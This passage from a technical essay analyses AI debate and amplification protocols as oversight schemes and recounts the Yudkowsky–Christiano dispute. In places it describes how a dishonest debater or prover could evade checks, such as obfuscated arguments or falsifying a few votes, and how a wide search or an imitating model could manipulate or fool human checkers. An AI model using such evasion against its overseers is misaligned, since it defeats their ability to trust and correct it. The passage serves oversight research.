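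A halving debate about a million-step run avoids this problem if both debaters can compute a million steps. Bob reruns the computation and compares Alice's midpoint with his own, so he always knows which half is false. This fails only when the run is too long for him to compute, or when the argument isn't a record of an agreed procedure that he can rerun.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than that. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation.

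For a deterministic computation that uses T steps and S cells of memory, the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T. For a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. The judge's work is proportional to S log T, and the judge consults a person a fixed number of times, regardless of how long the computation is. If the debaters can also question isolated copies of each other, the judge no longer has to read whole configurations, and its work is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to the person.

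These theorems cover long serial computation, provided the honest debater has enough compute to carry it out. In the deterministic case, debate therefore saves human time but no machine time. It also requires the debaters to correctly predict every human verdict the run depends on, because they have to work through the whole run.

When verdicts vary from person to person, the work required depends on K, which measures how much small changes in the verdicts' probabilities can change the probability of the final answer. For example, K is 5 if shifting every verdict's probability by at most 1% shifts the final answer's probability by at most 5%. The honest debater's work is proportional to K²·T·log T, and the number of human judgements is proportional to K². The honest side wins each debate with a probability of at least 60%, and the majority result of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

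In the paper's example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice states that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with her figure.

The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the review, but even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A more careful proof could probably reduce that a lot, because the constants in this one aren't optimized. The growth with K² is a more basic obstacle. If a result depends on 1,000 judgements all coming out "yes", K is 1,000 and K² is a million, so asking the 1,000 questions directly would take far fewer judgements.

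### Prover-estimator debate

Debate was originally meant to settle arguments too long for anyone to write out, a goal that doubly-efficient debate drops. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to restore it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability, a condition explained below.

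Alice splits her claim into a few parts. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false parts is, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen part until a person can judge what is left. In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with the human verdict.

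Suppose Alice splits the list of possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but not which. He treats each as equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that they can't all be true. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. She is probably right, but Bob is off by only ten percentage points. When she splits that range into ten, he gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor. After d rounds his estimate is wrong by about 1 in 10^d, so Alice gains almost nothing from her obfuscation.

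A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice by spreading small doubts over ten true claims. Alice can win only if small doubts about the parts of her argument don't defeat it, which is what the stability condition requires. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion needs all ten parts to be true, ρ is 10, because the ten doubts can add up. If it needs a majority of studies to favour a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

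For an argument of depth d, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against a dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her earnings on false claims to at most η, using a number of steps proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where q is the number of parts per split, n is the length of the question, and each step may consult Alice's own strategy. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs his estimates by gradient descent, and each step of the descent needs the true answers, so training would have to find him in another way.

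Stability rules out most serial computation. A run is correct only if both of its halves are, so ρ is 2, and a million steps need about 20 halvings. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is then 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. To keep a lying Alice's reward below that, Bob needs more than four trillion steps by this bound, even though he could rerun the computation in a million.

The protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, because a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. That criticism seems right for serial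 computation, where every honest argument is a long chain. Barnes was more hopeful about protocols that could tell whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one, as they would in a proof that a primality test works.

### Sampling the parts of an argument

Li and colleagues solve the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on individual parts, Bob can show this and win. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and the debate continues on that part. He calculates the probabilities from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

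For example, Alice claims that a majority of papers, two-thirds of them, support a modelling assumption. If there is no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob samples from the papers she counted in favour, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could reverse the majority, and Bob could reject her argument as too sensitive.

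The measure of sensitivity is again ρ, and if Alice's answer is wrong, one debate exposes her with a probability of at least

1/ρ^d.

With 99 parts per split, ρ = 4 and three rounds, the argument has 970,299 parts at the bottom level. One debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest debater, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

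Alice must be able to answer every question in her own argument and find an argument with low sensitivity. Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do substantially better under the usual assumptions. If human judgement is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different, any checker needs on the order of ρ^d questions to catch a false answer reliably. This count treats Bob and the judge as one checker, so it includes the verdicts that Bob predicts on his own. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks one question but Bob works through the whole run.

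This protocol doesn't save anything on a serial run either. If a million-step run is repeatedly halved, ρ^d is 2²⁰, so Bob's random choices reach a single wrong step about once in a million debates. Splitting the run into ten or a hundred pieces at a time also gives a ρ^d of about a million.

### One prover and spot checks

If a serial run is purely mechanical, the judge may not need Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum in which a single prover convinces a judge whose work grows roughly as S², with extra factors of log T, where S is the memory used and T is the number of steps. For a run that uses 100 cells of memory, S² is 10,000, even if the run takes a billion steps. The prover still has to do the full computation. The method relies on polynomials, so it fails when steps call on human judgement.

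Robust computations, described earlier, are an exception because their output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove two main versions of their result. One holds against a prover with unlimited computation and needs a number of human judgements proportional to d/ε, where d is the length of the longest chain of judgements in which each depends on the one before. The other needs only about 1/ε judgements whatever d is, but it relies on cryptography that the prover must be unable to break.

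In a chain, later questions depend on earlier answers. If the prover hasn't fixed the earlier answers, many slightly different sets of them could be consistent with what it says later, and it could choose whichever set suits the judge's checks. In the first version, the prover therefore sends a short checksum of each level's answers before the checks begin. In the second, it commits to the whole list at once with a fingerprint.

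In a chain of 1,000 judgements whose outcome stays the same if 1% of them are wrong, 1/ε is 100 but d/ε is 100,000, far more than the number of judgements in the chain. So only the cryptographic version helps with long robust chains.

But most long chains aren't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through repetition, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would protect a chain against occasional human mistakes, but not against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If eleven people answer each of 1,000 questions, the prover can change one step by falsifying only six of the 11,000 answers. The judge would need roughly 1,800 random checks to have a good chance of finding one of the six.

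The table compares the protocols on two tasks with 1,000 human verdicts each. In the first, a single wrong verdict changes the result. In the second, the result is a majority vote, and the liar claims a two-to-one majority when there was no majority. The table assumes that people answer the same question the same way every time.

| Protocol | Who must know the 1,000 verdicts | Judgements for a 95% chance of catching a lie, every verdict matters | The same, majority vote |
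|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | both debaters | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling by Bob | Alice | about 3,000 | 11 |
| One prover, random checks | the prover | 950 | 17 |

Doubly-efficient debate looks by far the best because the table counts only human judgements. It is the only one of the three in which the opponent also has to work through all the verdicts.

### Debaters who have to learn the judge

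All these protocols assume that the debaters can already predict the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop that assumption. Their debaters know only a set of possible judges and learn from the verdicts on a series of questions, without ever seeing the correct answers. They measure success by the number of questions on which the proposed answer is wrong.

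For debaters who cooperate and don't use randomness, the fewest mistakes they can guarantee equals the "debate learning dimension", which depends on the set of possible judges and the length of the debates. In one constructed case, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while debaters who each try to do as well as possible against the other can be wrong half the time.

The way a trainer scores the debaters also matters. A critic whose only goal is to minimise its worst-case number of losses has no reason to attack, because an opponent with the right answer and a perfect defence would win every round anyway. In another constructed case, a critic with this goal permanently leaves a wrong answer in place a quarter of the time. If the critic's score counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long training continues.

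Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes here than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus smaller terms. If the dimension is d and the judge is wrong k times, then for some sets of judges every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k·d. With a dimension of 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number below 16·k·d, so the general bound can't be much worse than that.

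These results put no limit on the debaters' computation and don't address how long it takes to find a good argument. Lechner and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. They doubt that AI systems will ever solve the hardest instances of NP problems, and expect their advantage over people to come from learned facts about the world. That may be true of many questions people want debates to settle. But knowledge of the world doesn't help with a million rounds of modular squaring, and a debater who can predict the judge perfectly still has to do the squaring.

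## What a successful simulation shows about the reasoners

If a tree of reasoners completes a very long computation without an error, and a debate confirms the result, the tree has done something none of its members could do alone. Amplification also requires the tree to work out what to compute and to give answers as trustworthy as the people in it.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a tree of copies of one clever agent. Each copy lives for a day, starting with only arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

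Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its error. It helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. These rates of change are called second derivatives, and a network with a million weights has a trillion of them, which form a table called the Hessian. The method measures how the slope changes along one direction at a time, by comparing the slope at two nearby points, so it never has to write out the table. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design.

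The theorems guarantee one route, in which someone writes a program for a mind that understands calculus and the agents each run one step of it. Yudkowsky ruled this out in his question because the agents would be doing the job of an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, without understanding the method that the program understands.

Yudkowsky compared this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for shuffling symbols. Searle used the story to argue that following rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky accepted that the room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside still can't make it order the dish they would like. In the same way, good people can run a program that does harm. Letting them write a different symbol when they object doesn't help, because they don't know what any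 of the symbols are for.

The queue machine described earlier is a real example, in which Gemini is given two symbols and applies one of 2,027 rules. The rules are the same whether the string encodes a payroll or a computer virus.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that combining well-meaning parts does not guarantee a well-meaning whole. His safety argument concerns the kind of optimisation the tree performs. He thought a system goes wrong because some process inside it searches hard for results that score well on a measure that differs from what people want. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without creating one, and repeat.

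Yudkowsky gave an example of how this could fail. The agents might run a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate answers and keeps the ones the agents approve of. If the algorithm becomes much cleverer than the agents, it may get their approval by manipulating them. Christiano accepted that amplification fails if this happens. When a reader accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards bad behaviour, he answered that removing it was the goal and listed sources of pressure he was still struggling with. One was optimisation that the people in the tree would do deliberately to stay competitive but might be unable to keep in line with what they want.

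The dispute is over whether a tree can do hard thinking without running a mind that its members don't understand. One reader of the exchange doubted that it could solve a problem such as working out how to copy a human brain into a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, couldn't match one scientist who thinks for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, since each might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and the rest of the week adding to it. But he didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, even though they would put in 190 years of labour. He thought the knowledge would no longer fit in any one head and the scientists would become "human transistors".

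Christiano answered that knowledge can be spread across people too. A theory might be "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B. He asked for an example of something a person can do with knowledge in their head that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge divided among its members. He argued that calculus isn't one, because anything with formal rules can be divided, and intuition mainly reaches the same conclusions faster.

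A small example supports him. To differentiate x² times sin x, a reasoner told only the product rule asks two others for the derivatives of x² and sin x, then combines their answers with algebra. A tree could calculate slopes and curvatures this way for a whole network. But the rules don't include the idea that curvature is worth calculating or that the big table is avoidable, which is what Yudkowsky asked about.

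Christiano proposed using search to handle leaps of insight. The tree collects many suggestions, perhaps ones that people would naturally come up with, and checks each one. The labour required depends on how soon a good suggestion can be recognised. Suppose an invention needs five ideas in a row, and a ten-minute reasoner finds the right next idea once in a thousand tries. If other reasoners can recognise each idea as progress, the tree needs about 5,000 suggestions. If they can only test the finished invention, it needs about 10¹⁵, or 19 billion years of labour.

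In training, the model stands in for most of the tree, so Christiano expected a wasteful search to add rounds of amplification without making each round much slower. But search brings back the risk of manipulation, because a wide enough search will also find suggestions that fool the checker. Christiano thought that putting far more work into checking than into searching could protect the tree, but he considered the question open.

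He conceded more about skills that a person has learned by long practice and can use only on a whole problem. A tree of people who each see only a short question can't use such a skill. It would have to relearn the skill from data, which leaves open whether people without that training would eventually succeed.

Another reader thought that scientific work often involves too much state to pass on, so each scientist spends the whole week catching up and is then replaced. This is roughly what happened to Ought's programmers.

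Christiano wanted to settle the dispute by experiment. In 2018 he expected that within a year or two people would show convincingly that they could break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors. When a reader asked two years later whether this had happened, he replied that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that the physics questions his team was working on were easier than the Hessian example. The later trials described above don't show this either, because in nearly all of them the designers chose the method or the members already had the knowledge.

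Current language models have made Yudkowsky's example easier. In 2018 Christiano thought that inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning, and models now produce research mathematics. But they were trained on a great deal of written mathematics, so every member of a tree built from them already knows calculus. The original difficulty would return if a problem required a concept that no member has.

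### Running a program, finding it, and trusting the result

People often treat three claims about trees as one:

- The tree can run any program it is given.
- The tree can find the program that a task needs.
- The tree stays as trustworthy as its members while it runs the program.

The theorems are about executing a computation. Given enough calls, and a memory store if the setup needs one, careful reasoners get the same result as the machine they simulate. MAKER's million-move run is a real example.

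The theorems give much less support to the claim about finding programs. In Hubinger's proofs, the human's strategy contains the rule table of a machine that solves the problem, and the definition of access doesn't depend on how the human got the table. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that this can mean very little. Printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever the input, is a problem in P because a program can contain the proof, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to find one.

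There is an exception when a fast test can recognise a good program. The tree can then try every program up to a certain length, and people can write down that strategy in advance. Finding a short program that passes a fast test is an NP problem, so even plain state passing can solve it in principle. In practice the search is infeasible, because there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 500 characters with a hundred options for each character.

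Many tasks have no such test. Yudkowsky contrasted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with a Go-playing network that has no access to the result of the game. AlphaGo could improve by searching ahead and learning from the search, because the rules of Go determine who won. The other network only learns to imitate its own longer deliberation, so Yudkowsky argued that it can get no better than the opinion it would eventually reach. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought this would be good enough, because people's answers to the questions that matter would eventually converge on good ones. Neither man had evidence that would decide this, and the theorems don't bear on it.

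It's much easier to check that a program does a job than that it does nothing else, so even a perfect test may leave out something important. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a program solves the Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A test that checks for a solved cube would pass it.

The theorems refute the general form of the claim about trust, that honest and careful members are enough to make a tree safe. If a tree can run every program, then for any harmful program, some tree of honest, careful people runs it. Trust in the program does carry over, because the result is good if the program is good and the members follow it. One commenter on the exchange concluded that the members' values then hardly matter as long as they do their duties, and that the whole safety problem becomes how to combine their work.

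The members could refuse to run any program they hadn't checked. No general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, since such a method would solve the halting problem, but the members can limit themselves to programs written in a way they can follow. The tree then can't run every program, and whether it can still do enough is again the question about decomposition.

Another commenter suggested companies as a middle case. A company does things that no employee could do alone, and it sometimes behaves somewhat badly but rarely disastrously. He thought this might be because its executives have a rough picture of the whole plan, while relying on managers for the details. A trustworthy tree seems to need the same arrangement. If only a yes or no reaches the top, as in the PSPACE proof, nobody has that picture unless they had it before the run began.

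Amplification has a further gap because its members are models that imitate people. Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to write a Go program whose play a scholar can't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to write one that beats him. An imitation that passes inspection may still differ from the person in any way that inspectors don't notice. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on exact imitation. He hoped that a stronger overseer with some view of the model's inner workings would catch bad behaviour, and he called this a hard problem too.

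### Whether to take the complexity classes literally

A reader of Hubinger's post objected that no machine can solve large problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models that the usual safety arguments are about.

When the reader wrote this, the argument depended on the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* removes the need for that assumption in the case of amplification, because P and EXP are known to differ.

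Rohin Shah, who had defended trees of models against the comparison with bureaucracies, answered that the complexity classes are an analogy in which P stands for whatever the human can do. On that reading, the first step becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the human can't, which is far less plausible. He added that the literal reading has an odd consequence. If people can solve everything in P and no machine can solve anything outside P, then no machine can solve anything that people can't.

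The other reader replied that the proofs do use problems in P, such as looking up a machine's next step in its table, and that AI may well offer only a polynomial speed-up over people. A polynomial speed-up could still be enormous, enough for a machine to do in a second what takes a person a century.

Shah's analogy justifies the comparison between schemes, but not the safety argument. He granted that trained models won't be optimal, and in the PSPACE proof even a tiny shortfall can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a run has a million positions, and at one of them, halfway through, the model puts 99% of its probability on the wrong verdict. The human handling the previous position asks the model about this one, gets the wrong verdict and repeats it. A model that gives this verdict for every earlier position, including the original question, therefore matches the human perfectly at all of them.

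If all million positions come up equally often in training, the average penalty is about 0.000005, compared with 0.69 for a model that guesses at random. This model is almost perfect by the training measure, yet it gets the original question wrong. The proof guarantees a correct answer only when the penalty is exactly zero, not when it is slightly higher.

Shah still found the proofs worthwhile. He compared them to proofs that a reinforcement learning method finds the best behaviour given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has unlimited data, but he trusts a method more if it began with such a proof and researchers then adjusted it based on experiments. He was less impressed by the proofs that simulate Turing machines than by the original proof for debate, because he didn't expect any of these schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. In the debate proof, the players narrow a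 disagreement down to one point, which is also why people hope real debates will favour honesty. His ranking is sensible, because a proof supports a scheme more when it relies on the mechanism that people would use in practice.

The human in the proofs also has no fixed time limit, unlike any real person. A person who has ten minutes and reads 250 words a minute can read at most 2,500 words. There are finitely many questions of that length, so in principle a table could list the person's answer to each. A program could contain that table, so every problem restricted to such questions is in P, and the complexity classes all coincide for such a person.

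This matters very little for cell-by-cell recomputation. Suppose a ten-minute person can handle step numbers of up to 500 digits. If the machine takes 2 to the power n² steps on a question of n symbols, the theorem's strategy works for questions of up to 40 symbols and fails beyond that. But the run for a 40-symbol question already takes about 10⁴⁸¹ steps, so the tree runs out of calls long before the person runs out of time to read. It matters more for state passing, because an ordinary program can easily have more than 2,500 words of state.

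Another comment under Hubinger's post describes the kind of help people are more likely to want from AI. In its example, people have no good method for estimating the efficiency of a new wind turbine design, so they ask a general AI, which invents a fast way of solving the equations and runs it. The problem was already in P, but people didn't have a program to solve it. A tree of ten-minute reasoners could run the AI's method once someone supplied it, but the complexity class results don't show that the tree would have invented it.
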